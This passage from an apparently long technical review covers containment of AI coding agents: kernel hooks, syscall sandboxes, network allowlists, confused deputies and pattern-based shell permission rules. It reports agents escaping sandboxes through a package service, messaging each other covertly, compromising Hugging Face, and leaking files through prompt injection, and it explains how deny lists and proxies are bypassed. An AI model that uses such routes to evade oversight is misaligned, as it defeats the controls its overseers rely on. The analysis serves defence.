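The derived figure of 13 paths assumes a check that covers every event visible to the kernel. A real kernel check runs only at chosen points in the kernel's code, called hooks. Zheng and colleagues list the events that ActPlane hooks, including starting and ending processes, opening, reading, writing and deleting files, and making network connections. ActPlane's guarantee covers only events that reach one of its configured hooks.

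ActPlane missed the UDP message because the message needed no connection, and ActPlane has no hook for sending a message without one. Toyoda and colleagues treat this as a documented gap in the tool. *Stop Means Stop* gives good reason to agree, since its own kernel control hooks message sends as well as connections and refuses UDP messages to any address except the permission gate's. A kernel hook on message sends could therefore have caught the message.

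The seven missed tool calls are harder to explain, because ActPlane hooks reads, writes and connections, and a tool call over HTTP or a pipe would normally involve some of these. Toyoda and colleagues say ActPlane missed them because it has no hook that covers those channels, but they don't elaborate. The reason may be that ActPlane's rules refer to programs, file paths and network addresses, and a request sent through a pipe or an already open connection may not match any of them.

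A kernel check may also act too late. According to Zheng and colleagues, ActPlane can refuse an operation before it happens or kill the responsible process afterwards, using different kernel mechanisms for each. On the machine used for the guardscope run, it loaded in the mode that observes and kills, and its only denial was to kill a process as it started. Killing a process may be enough to stop a program, but it doesn't restore a file that the process has already deleted. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

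### Do built-in file tools escape the harness's check?

One of Toyoda and colleagues' classifications looks wrong. They give Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools as examples of operations by the harness itself, one of the five paths that supposedly have no check outside the kernel. But Anthropic documents permission rules for these tools.

Claude Code's file tools run inside its own process, where permission rules control them, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. Anthropic says that a rule denying reads of a path stops the Read tool from opening it and also blocks the Edit and Write tools there. Users can also attach their own script, which runs before nearly every tool call and can refuse it. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed file edits as needing the user's approval by default and file reads as not needing it.

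The harness checks only the request for a file and doesn't observe the file operation that follows, but this doesn't justify the classification. Toyoda and colleagues count an ordinary shell command as checked based on the request alone, even though a command can do far more than its text reveals. By the same standard, a call to a file tool is checked too. Their own example of what a harness check can inspect is a call to `read_file`.

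The measured runs don't settle the question, because they used Pi, not Claude Code. File writes bypassed Pi's permission rules in every run. However, an earlier version of Pi's documentation shows a hook that receives tool calls by name and can block them, and a permission add-on for Pi applies path rules to its built-in file tools. So either the workload didn't write files through those tools, or the rules under test didn't cover the writes. Either way, the runs don't show that a harness can't check its own file tools.

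For Claude Code, then, the file tools belong with the paths that the harness checks. The category that Toyoda and colleagues put them in should hold only operations that harness code performs without a tool call to inspect. Claude Code has some coverage even there, since Anthropic says it tries to apply read bans to files that a user mentions in a prompt, where the model has made no call.

Like other harness rules, these miss a script that opens the file itself. They also miss a recursive search that reads the file without naming it. Claude Code's optional sandbox can cover both, but it applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is believing that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

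A read ban covers more when the user writes it as a permission rule than when they write it in the sandbox settings. A ban in the sandbox settings does not stop the Read tool. If the ban is a permission rule, Claude Code also adds the path to the sandbox's restrictions, so with the sandbox on, one rule covers both the file tools and the scripts. Local tool servers remain outside the sandbox. Claude Code can refuse a call to one, but once it allows the call, the server runs with the user's full access. To confine the server too, the user has to run it, or all of Claude Code, inside a container or a similar boundary.

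## Checks at the system call

Programs can't reach files or the network without going through the kernel, so the system call is an obvious place for a check. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of lecture notes, compares this with putting the check in a library. Nothing separates a library from the rest of the program, so a malicious program could corrupt the library's data. The kernel is already isolated from the program, and a check there works on existing programs without changes.

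Security researchers were building sandboxes that check system calls long before there were AI agents to confine. The serious flaws in those early sandboxes explain much about which rules today's sandboxes can and can't express.

### How a call gets a decision

*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) presented Janus, a sandbox for the viewers that web browsers launched to display downloaded files. One such viewer, Ghostscript, displays PostScript documents. Because PostScript is a full programming language, a malicious document could take over the viewer and act with all of the user's permissions. An agent that reads a web page containing a prompt injection is in a similar position.

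The first Janus watched programs through a debugging facility in the Solaris operating system. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes a later version for Linux, in which a small module inside the kernel intercepts calls and an ordinary program called `janus` holds the policy. If the mail tool that sends Alice her summary ran under this version, opening the attachment would go as follows:

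1. The mail tool asks the kernel to open `/work/reports/summary-v3.pdf`, and the processor switches from the tool's code to the kernel's.
2. A hook at the kernel's entry point hands the request to the module, because `open` is on the list of sensitive calls.
3. The module puts the mail tool to sleep and notifies `janus`.
4. `janus` asks the module for the details of the call, compares them with the policy and returns a decision.
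5. If the decision is to allow the call, the kernel carries on as usual. Otherwise it abandons the call and the mail tool receives an error.

After that, the mail tool can read the open file any number of times. Goldberg and colleagues put their file checks on `open` and allowed every `read` and `write`, since a program can only use those calls on something it has already opened. This also kept Janus fast, with no significant slowdown in tests with Ghostscript and a video player.

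A Janus policy could name file paths, and it could limit network connections by host and port. Janus refused any call that no part of the policy allowed. Provos (2003), in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, presented a more expressive system called Systrace, which translated the arguments of each call into readable text before applying the policy. Here is a rule from each:

```
path allow read,write /tmp/*
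native-bind: sockaddr match "inet-*:53" then permit
```

The Janus rule allows reading and writing under `/tmp`. The Systrace rule lets a name server, which translates internet names into addresses, listen on port 53. Systrace rules could also depend on which user was running the program, or leave a decision to that user.

Few people would write a full policy of this kind by hand, so Systrace could generate one by running a program and recording its system calls. One company that hosted Unix accounts used Systrace to confine more than 200 users, with separate policies for about 250 applications. The average policy allowed 71 of the several hundred system calls that a Unix system usually offers.

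This approach suits a name server, which does much the same thing every day, better than an agent with a shell, whose next task may need programs that no training run included. Provos also assumed that the program was not malicious and handled only harmless data during training. He acknowledged that even under a correct policy, an intruder could still abuse whatever the program was meant to do, which leaves many possible abuses when an agent's job includes sending mail.

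Systrace's timings show why designers like simple rules. A trivial system call took 0.35 microseconds without Systrace and 0.46 when the kernel decided from a built-in table, but almost 38 when the kernel had to consult the separate policy program. The table was fast partly because it ignored the call's arguments, so any rule that mentioned a file name needed the policy program.

### Garfinkel's five problems

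Garfinkel worked on the later version of Janus and sorted its problems into five groups. Most arise because, in the steps above, one program interprets a request and the kernel then carries it out.

A monitor can go wrong if it keeps its own copy of information the kernel holds. Garfinkel's example is a policy that let a web server listen on port 80 with TCP, the protocol for ordinary web connections, but not with UDP. Programs refer to their network sockets by number, and Janus kept a list of which numbers were TCP. The list didn't account for one of the ways a program can reassign a number, so Janus could treat a UDP socket as TCP and approve it. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and others had looked it over, but nobody noticed the error until the code was rewritten several years later. The new version got the socket's protocol from the kernel instead of keeping a list.

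Indirect paths to a resource are also easy to overlook. A policy may block a program from opening certain files but let it talk to a local service that reads them and answers questions about them. The program can then get the information without opening the files.

Races occur because the check and the action happen at different times. Suppose a policy lets a program write to one file but only read a second. The program asks to write to the first file, using a name that another process can redirect. If that process redirects the name to the second file after Janus checks the request but before the kernel opens the file, the program gets write access to the second file, even though Janus applied its rule correctly.

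Janus's developers tried to prevent such races by forbidding some file operations and allowing the rest, but each rule they tried missed some cases involving symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to other paths. Forbidding new links to restricted files left existing links in place. Forbidding programs to create or rename links did not stop them from renaming a directory that contained one. Refusing to open a path that ended in a link did not catch links earlier in the path. Garfinkel concluded that forbidding calls did not seem able to solve the problem in general.

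Finally, refusing a system call can do damage. Some server programs start with administrator rights and give them up before handling outside requests. If the sandbox blocks the call that gives up the rights, and the program never checks whether the call worked, it keeps running with full administrator rights. Garfinkel found this flaw in several common FreeBSD servers. He advised sandbox designers either to allow such calls or to stop the program.

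Provos knew about these problems and designed Systrace to avoid the races. It worked out the full file name, stored it where the program could not change it and made the kernel use the stored copy. He wrote that this solved the problem, but later research contradicted him. Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), a post on a security research blog, reports a paper on compromising protection systems of this type, including Systrace. OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system that had included Systrace, eventually looked for an alternative. Its 2015 slides mention races and say that Systrace was hard to use intelligently. They list only one success in more than ten years: the sandbox around the part of the OpenSSH login server that runs before a user has logged in.

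### Changing what a rule refers to

According to the MIT notes, the main difficulty is that a system call doesn't contain all the information needed for a decision. Whether a program should read from "file 5" depends on which file has that number, and whether it should open `report.pdf` depends on the directory it is working in. The kernel has these facts, but a monitor at the kernel's entrance has to collect them separately, and they may change while it does so. Some later designers moved the check deeper into the kernel, while others did without the details that caused trouble.

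Linux Security Modules, or LSM, took the first course. Wright and colleagues (2002), in *LSM Design*, placed hooks in the kernel just before it accesses an internal object such as a file. By then the kernel has followed the path and found the file, so a security module doesn't have to repeat the work. *Linux Security Module Framework* gives this as the reason for not checking at the system call, where the kernel hasn't yet resolved the path to an object. The module decides whether a process may perform the requested operation on that object. It can mostly only add refusals, because the kernel doesn't call it for accesses that the kernel would refuse anyway.

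Seccomp, another Linux mechanism, checks system calls as they enter the kernel. A program installs a filter, and the kernel runs it on each call's number and arguments. When a program opens a file, the argument that identifies the file is a pointer, the location in memory where the file name is stored. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, filters can't follow pointers. Because a filter never reads the names, it avoids the race over names in memory, but it also can't single out the salary list when forbidding a program to open files. Network addresses are also passed by pointer, so a filter can block the creation of all internet sockets but can't choose between two servers.

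The documentation states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It is meant to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach, since any part might contain a bug. A filter can also forward a call to a separate supervisor program, which can read the file name. This is the same arrangement as in Janus and has the same races, and the documentation warns supervisors to copy the arguments before deciding. A system that asks a language model to judge calls, as *AgentBouncer* does, would have to be especially careful about this, because the model may be slow to answer.

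OpenBSD replaced Systrace with pledge, which sorts system calls into groups that programmers can remember. The manual page, *pledge*, calls these groups "promises" and lists ones such as `rpath` for reading files, `inet` for internet connections and `exec` for starting other programs. A program states which promises it needs, and by default the kernel kills it if it attempts anything else. The program can give up more abilities later but can never regain one.

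Some promises come close to describing a purpose. The `dns` promise lets a program look up internet names without giving it general network access. The kernel can distinguish these lookups from other network use because OpenBSD's standard library marks the sockets it uses for them, and the kernel requires that mark for a connection to port 53. OpenBSD's developers had to build this distinction into both the library and the kernel.

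In *evolution of seccomp*, Kees Cook (2015) thought pledge used the same ideas as seccomp with less granularity, and that a library could reproduce it by sorting calls into categories. He was probably right about the mechanism, but OpenBSD had struggled to get people to use Systrace, which offered fine detail. Pledge's coarser groups do lose some of that detail. `rpath` doesn't specify which files a program may read, so OpenBSD added a companion call, unveil, to name them. According to OpenBSD's slides on unveil, about 40 of the system's own programs used it before its release, many with a single simple line.

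Landlock combines several of these ideas on Linux. It is built on LSM's hooks, but a program can use it to restrict itself without administrator rights. *Landlock*, the kernel's guide for programmers (Salaün, 2026), describes file rules that name a directory and apply to everything beneath it, and network rules that name a TCP or UDP port. It also describes rules for special administrative powers and for creating isolated environments inside the machine.

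Landlock's network rules are less expressive than those Janus supported in 1996, because they specify ports but not hosts. The mail tool in the example connects to the mail service on port 443, which nearly every secure website also uses. If Landlock allows that port, the tool can connect to any of those websites.

Landlock allows a program to access a file only if every set of rules the program has accepted allows it. A set allows access if any of its rules along the file's path does, so if one rule opens the whole project folder, a narrower rule in the same set can't close a single file inside it. To exclude that file, the developer has to list the permitted parts of the folder separately, which is why Salaün recommends granting access as far down the directory tree as possible.

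The same settings may also protect less on an older kernel. Landlock's interface gained its first network rules in version 4 and rules for UDP in version 10. Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports and drop the others. That is better than no protection, but a user can't tell from the policy alone what the kernel will block.

| Mechanism | What a rule can refer to | Restrictions on programs it starts |
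|---|---|---|
| Janus | File paths, network hosts and ports | Janus monitors them too |
| Systrace | File paths, network addresses, users | They inherit the policy or get their own |
| LSM | Processes and kernel objects, such as files | The security module decides |
| Seccomp | System call numbers and numeric arguments | They inherit the filter |
| Pledge | Groups of operations, such as reading files | None, unless the parent sets them |
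| Landlock | Directory trees, ports, administrative powers | They inherit the rules |

### Sandboxes for coding agents

Coding agents use sandboxes that the operating system enforces, so their developers don't need to intercept calls themselves. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. The kernel enforces a Seatbelt profile of operations and paths. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command with a restricted view of the machine. Codex originally used Landlock and seccomp, and later adopted bubblewrap alongside seccomp.

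Bubblewrap assembles a file system for the command before it starts, rather than comparing each file name with a list. It includes only the directories that the command may use and makes some of them read-only. The command cannot see any directory that Bubblewrap leaves out. Bubblewrap can also give the command a private network with no route to the outside.

In early 2026, Codex had three sandbox modes. In `read-only`, commands can read files but can't change them. In `workspace-write`, they can also write to the project folder and temporary folders, but they have no network access unless the user turns it on. `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox. Even in `workspace-write`, Codex keeps its own configuration folder inside the project read-only. This follows Anderson's requirement that a program be unable to alter the check on it.

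Claude Code's sandboxed shell similarly lets commands write to the working folder and its subfolders, and sends their network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. Both products have tended to restrict writing more than reading. By default, a command could read most of the user's files, including the salary list in the example, unless someone had blocked access. That makes sense for programming, where commands need libraries and settings from across the machine, but it means that keeping private data from getting out depends on the network restrictions.

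Claude Code builds the sandbox's list of paths from the sandbox's own settings and the permission rules for the built-in file tools. A rule that bans reading a path therefore also applies to sandboxed commands, and a rule that lets the Edit tool change a folder also lets those commands write there.

The original rule names a tool and a path, but the Edit tool doesn't exist at the kernel level, so the kernel can enforce only the path. A user who trusts Claude to make visible edits to a configuration folder may not want every installation script to write there too. Blocking the scripts while allowing Claude's edits would take a separate ban in the sandbox's settings.

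Rules that use patterns can also be hard to enforce. A user might ban reading any file whose name ends in `.env`, since such files often hold passwords. Bubblewrap works with particular files and folders, so the harness has to list the matching files before the command runs. If the command then creates or downloads another `.env` file, the list won't include it. A Seatbelt profile can contain the pattern itself, so the same rule may cover different files on a Mac and a Linux machine.

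### What child processes inherit

The best argument for a kernel check is that it covers programs the harness has no information about. When an agent runs a project's tests, the harness may receive a two-word command. That command can start a test runner, which starts a compiler, which starts a script from a package downloaded last year.

Each time a confined program started another, Janus had to make a copy of itself to watch the new one. Modern kernels pass the restrictions on automatically. A program under a seccomp filter can start others only if the filter allows it, and they inherit the same filter. Salaün describes a similar guarantee for Landlock, under which a program's restrictions apply to all its later descendants and nobody can remove them.

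Pledge is an exception that would matter for an agent. If a program with the `exec` promise starts another program, the new one runs without any pledge unless the first has set promises for it in advance. OpenBSD designed pledge for developers to restrict their own programs, and the manual says that the new program will "hopefully" make its own pledge soon. A harness can't rely on that when the model chooses the program.

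A process also passes its restrictions only to its descendants. An existing service isn't a descendant of the agent, so when the agent asks it to do something, it acts without the agent's restrictions. This is Garfinkel's indirect path again, and it is why a job that the agent leaves with a scheduler can escape the sandbox. Landlock partly addresses this by letting a program give up the ability to send signals to processes outside its own sandbox, or to connect to certain local sockets that outside processes have opened. This closes some routes to outside services, but the developer has to know that the routes exist and choose to close them.

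### The kernel check as a backstop

Goldberg and colleagues based Janus on the assumption that a program can do little harm if the sandbox suitably restricts its access to the operating system. This was reasonable for a document viewer, which did not need to contact anyone. An agent that sends mail needs a connection to the mail service, and most of the harm it could do with mail would go through that connection.

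The encryption that hides the recipient and the message from the kernel also hides which account the agent is using. A user's work and private accounts with the same provider use the same addresses and ports, and the login details are encrypted. The effects of a request to a remote service also occur outside the user's machine. An agent can delete a company's customer database with one short request, and the traffic on the user's machine is much the same as for a harmless query.

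*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, February 2026) is a proposed specification for systems that check agents' actions. It compares four places for the check: a gateway, the agent's own code, the kernel, and a hook that an outside vendor provides. Errico rates the kernel as the hardest to bypass, but rates it low for understanding what an action means and "none" for knowledge of the session.

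AARM divides actions into those that are always forbidden and those that are acceptable only in some contexts. A kernel check handles the first group well, for example by blocking access to a sensitive file or connections to a known malicious address. For the second group, Errico gives the example of an agent that wants to delete database records. A policy might normally refuse this but allow it if the user had asked the agent to "clean up my test data". The kernel has no record of what the user asked, so a product that works only in the kernel can't comply with AARM. Errico recommends kernel checks as a backstop behind a check with more information.

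The ratings are Errico's judgements about types of design, not test results, and two of them need qualification. He allows that an agent could escape a kernel check by running outside the monitored environment, and asking an unmonitored local service for help may be enough to do this. The rating of "none" for context is too low. LSM lets a security module attach its own labels to kernel objects, so a module could mark any process that opens the salary list and then refuse it all outside connections. This would stop the process from sending salaries out directly, and the module would not need any information about the user's request. It would also block some harmless messages, because the kernel can't detect whether a message contains salaries.

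The recommendation is sound. A kernel rule can close the salary folder to every program the agent starts, whatever language the program is written in and however many other programs it goes through. Choosing between Alice and Bob still requires a check that can read the message.

Goldberg and colleagues had already met a version of this problem in 1996. To draw on the screen, their viewers had to connect to the X display server, which managed the windows. X gave every connected program full access to all the others on the display. Janus could allow or refuse the connection, but it couldn't restrict a viewer to drawing in its own window. So they allowed viewers to connect only to a proxy that understood the display's protocol and kept each viewer inside its own window.

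## Network allowlists and services that act for the agent

Coding agents' network restrictions also rely on a proxy, but it usually interprets much less of the traffic than the X proxy did. The user or developer supplies an allowlist of internet hosts that the agent's programs may contact, and the proxy blocks connections to any other host.

### How the proxy decides

In Claude Code's sandbox, a shell command can reach the network only through the proxy. If the mail tool ran under these restrictions, Anthropic's documentation implies that sending Alice the summary would go roughly as follows:

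1. The mail tool asks the proxy for a connection to `mail.example.com` on port 443.
2. The proxy compares the hostname with its lists of allowed and denied hosts. It also compares the port if the rule gives one.
3. If the lists allow the host, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or certain other local addresses.
4. Otherwise it opens the connection and passes encrypted traffic back and forth without reading it.

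The third step matters because whoever controls an approved name can change the address it points to.

The allowlist is more precise than a Landlock rule, which can't specify a host. The sandbox also blocks traffic that bypasses the proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect even to an allowed host, and UDP messages can't leave the sandbox. But the allowlist, like the rest of the sandbox, covers only shell commands, so it doesn't limit Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages.

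An allowlist can stop leaks that a check on the user's intent would miss. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt included ordinary set-up steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a check that compared the action with the user's request would have allowed it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the leak.

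### What a hostname leaves out

Like a network address, a hostname doesn't identify the recipient or the account, so a rule that allows `mail.example.com` lets the agent write to Bob or send the summary from somebody else's account. The rule also allows any other request the host accepts.

The gap is widest for hosts that serve many people and purposes. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, warns that allowing `github.com` gives an agent access to everything users have put there, and that the agent could leak data through it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for Codex's cloud tasks, describes a preset list of 71 domains that developers commonly need. Most belong to software projects and package registries, but the list also includes `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`.

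Some filters accept more detailed rules. GitHub lets users of its Copilot coding agent specify web addresses as well as domains. Codex can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods meant for reading. A proxy can apply such a limit only to traffic it can read. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that Codex's read-only mode disables SOCKS5, a protocol for relaying arbitrary connections, because the proxy can't tell what an encrypted connection is doing.

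Even when the proxy can read the method, the receiving server decides what a request does. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a public wiki to communicate. Alderson wrote on his blog that OpenAI's proxy blocked POST, the usual method for submitting data, but the agents could still write to the internet. The allowlist also included a whole cloud-storage domain.

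Anthropic ran into the account problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The product needs Anthropic's programming interface to work, so the allowlist had to include that interface's host. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account at that host. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist, and Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had worked perfectly even though the data was exfiltrated.

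Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as permission to use every function the host offers. To fix the leak, it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that reads traffic to Anthropic's interface and passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token, which blocks requests made with an attacker's account. Anthropic could do this because it issues the tokens and knows how its interface uses them. A developer who wanted the same check for someone else's mail service would have to learn how that service identifies accounts.

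Claude Code has a related feature that keeps credentials away from the commands that use them. A command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real credential only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. This stops a command from sending the user's credential to other hosts. It would not have stopped the Cowork leak, because the credential used there belonged to the attacker.

Using the right account may not be enough either. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, discusses a Claude-powered agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, and the service never checked whose reservation the agent was cancelling. CoSAI says no sandbox would have prevented this, because the agent's permission covered which function it could call but not whose reservation it could change. The booking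 service is largely at fault, but an agent's developer can't assume that every approved host checks permissions properly.

### The confused deputy

An approved host may also have access that the agent lacks, and may use it when the agent asks. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a problem of this kind at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output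 replaced the billing records.

The operating system applied its rule correctly, but the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and could not specify which to use for a particular file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy for this reason.

Checking filenames inside the compiler would not have worked well. Refusing every file in the compiler's directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the change didn't cover permissions for things other than files.

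Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. Under this design, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a filename. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't give the compiler one.

An allowlist identifies a host, but the authority for what happens there comes from a login or from the host's own permissions. Suppose the list includes a service that downloads files from the internet on request. When the agent asks for a file, the service makes a second request under its own permissions. The agent's allowlist doesn't apply to that second request, even if it goes to a site that the agent may not contact.

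### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could install software through an internal package service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the service could reach the internet to download packages, and agents in separate sandboxes could store files on it. The agents used it to exchange messages and reach outside sites, then compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

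Agents had already used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet in May. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter access controls and resumed the tests. Within days, agents were using it for both purposes again.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents wrote their first messages without exploiting any vulnerability, using shared credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages. Anyone allowed to use the service was also allowed to leave notes in it. The agents did need flaws in the service to reach the internet, but those flaws would have mattered much less if the service had been unable to contact arbitrary sites.

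*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* interprets the incident as a failure of three principles. Complete mediation failed because OpenAI restricted the agents' direct connections but not the requests that the package service could make for them. The shared storage broke the rules on information flow by letting data pass between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The service also violated least privilege, because agents that needed only packages could use it to make arbitrary internet requests.

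This reading fits OpenAI's account, and it implies that no single fix would have been enough. The forum writer deepy suggests giving agents a local copy of the packages they need instead of a proxy to a public registry. The service would then have no internet access to misuse. But deepy would still worry about agents coordinating through such offline services, so the developer would also have to prevent one run from writing anything that another could read.

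### Capable models and containment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. Schneier (2026) takes this view of ordinary virtual machines in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, where his verdict is "It won't work." He quotes someone who tried to contain GPT 5.6-Cyber in one and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features an agent could attack.

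The messages in the package service changed what other agents did. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, thinks that personal agents connected by email or shared documents could pass on harmful instructions in the same way, like a computer worm. A stronger virtual machine wouldn't solve this problem. A network allowlist would normally permit email and shared documents, because users want their agents to have them.

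*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows a badly implemented boundary, not a failure of containment in general. An adequate boundary has to include shared services and indirect routes. The paper also gives three reasons to rely on explicit policies rather than on the model's behaviour. People can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, and can check the rules and their enforcement against a specification. They can also remove permissions without reopening anything the policy already forbade, provided the enforcement stays correct.

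One episode in OpenAI's technical report supports this reply. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out only through the package service. So a separate network control still worked after the virtual machine had failed, and the weak point was the exception OpenAI had made for installing software. Anthropic had a similar experience with Cowork, where the established isolation software worked but the company's own allowlist proxy failed.

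The reply is less convincing as a prediction, because its third advantage assumes correct enforcement, which a capable agent may be able to break. The AI agents in the July incident found previously unknown flaws in the package service. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they also used a recently disclosed Linux flaw to take over a machine the tests ran on. The paper accepts that building a sound boundary is difficult, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services. That is a good reason to keep such services out of the boundary where possible, but doing so doesn't guarantee that what remains will withstand the next model.

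### What OpenAI is changing

OpenAI's August 2026 plan says that technical controls now prohibit high-risk or untrusted workloads from having "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive means through another system. These workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only when a specific task needs it. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case. OpenAI is also limiting outbound access across its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations, and adding controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network restrictions.

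OpenAI requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It restricts network access separately at the sandbox and across the surrounding cluster, so that defeating one layer doesn't open a route out. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still contact. It is also building tools that use its own models to test these boundaries regularly.

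These changes address the failures that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identified, but the cached internet service will still act on the agents' behalf. In May, agents with access to an earlier web cache used credentials they found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. Whether the new service prevents this depends on which requests it forwards and whose credentials it accepts.

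## Rules that match shell commands as text

A network proxy allows or blocks a connection when a running program requests it. The harness can check earlier, after the model proposes a shell command but before the command runs. At that point it has the command's text, which many coding agents compare with patterns written by the user or the vendor.

A tool's name usually narrows down what a call can do, as with `send_email`, but Claude Code's shell tool, `Bash`, takes a whole program as a single string. One call may list the reports folder, while another may delete it or mail the summary to Bob. A rule that uses only the tool's name can only turn the shell on or off. Any finer rule requires working out the action from the program's text.

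### Claude Code's rule language

In Anthropic's documentation, a permission rule has the form `Tool` or `Tool(specifier)`. For `Bash`, the specifier is a pattern for the command. The agent that handles Alice's summary might run under these settings:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(git log *)", "Bash(npm test *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(rm *)", "Read(//work/reports/salaries.csv)"]
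  }
}
```

The agent may view the project's history in git, a program that records versions of files, and may run the project's tests. It must ask before uploading changes with `git push`. The last line forbids deleting files with `rm` or reading the salary list.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. More specific rules get no priority, so if an administrator denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud, a user can't allow one harmless `aws` command. When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user, except for a built-in set of commands that Anthropic treats as read-only, such as `ls` and `cat`.

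The `*` stands for any text, including spaces. `Bash(git log *)` covers `git log` with any options, while `Bash(git *)` covers everything git can do. `Bash(ls*)` matches `lsof`, a different program, but `Bash(ls *)` doesn't, because of the space before the `*`. In May 2026, Anthropic's sample settings allowed `Bash(git * main)`. By October, Claude Code warned at startup about allow rules of this shape, because the `*` can match any git subcommand, as well as an option that makes git run another program.

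Claude Code splits a shell command into parts before matching it against permission rules. Suppose the agent proposes `timeout 60 npm test && git push`. Claude Code splits this at `&&` and removes `timeout 60`, a wrapper that only limits how long the tests may run. If `npm test` matches an allow rule and `git push` matches an ask rule, the user gets a prompt. The command runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it, even a part inside a loop.

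A command can begin by setting a variable that changes how the program behaves. Claude Code's deny rules match such a command whatever the variable is, but its allow rules match only if Anthropic considers the variable safe. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it doesn't treat the command as read-only. In manual mode, it always asks for permission to run commands longer than 10,000 characters.

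The list of wrappers is fixed, however. It leaves out `devbox run`, which runs a command inside a development environment, so a rule allowing `Bash(devbox run *)` approves any command placed after `devbox run`. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command.

### One effect, many commands

The main difficulty with system calls was that different actions could have the same description. Shell text adds the opposite problem, because many different commands can have the same effect.

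Anthropic warns that patterns for a command's arguments are fragile. Its example is `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, a rule meant to restrict the download program `curl` to GitHub. The pattern fails to match if an option comes before the address, or if the address starts with `https`, is stored in a variable, or is a short link that redirects to GitHub. Anthropic's list of variations in May also included an extra space, but the October version does not. Programmers write commands in all these forms without trying to evade the rule.

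When an allow rule fails to match, the user usually sees an unnecessary prompt. When a deny rule fails to match, the command goes to the other rules, and one of them may allow it. For example, a rule denying `git push *` misses a push that has an option between `git` and `push`. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of the command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

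Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often deny lists have such gaps. They collected 1,709 lists from projects on GitHub that used Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They then considered seven file operations, including reading, copying and deleting. They used a language model to generate commands for each operation and ran the commands in a sandbox to confirm that they worked.

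Among lists that blocked at least one command for an operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% missed another command that performs the same operation, depending on which operation it was. On average, a list needed 217 more commands to block file reading completely and 54 more to block deletion.

The percentages probably include some lists that failed to block operations their writers never meant to block. Chen and Lin assume that a list is meant to block an operation if any command on it can perform that operation, so they count a rule against running Python as an attempt to control files. Also, a command that a deny list misses doesn't necessarily run, since the harness may still ask the user. But the model surely didn't think of every command, so the true number of gaps per list is higher.

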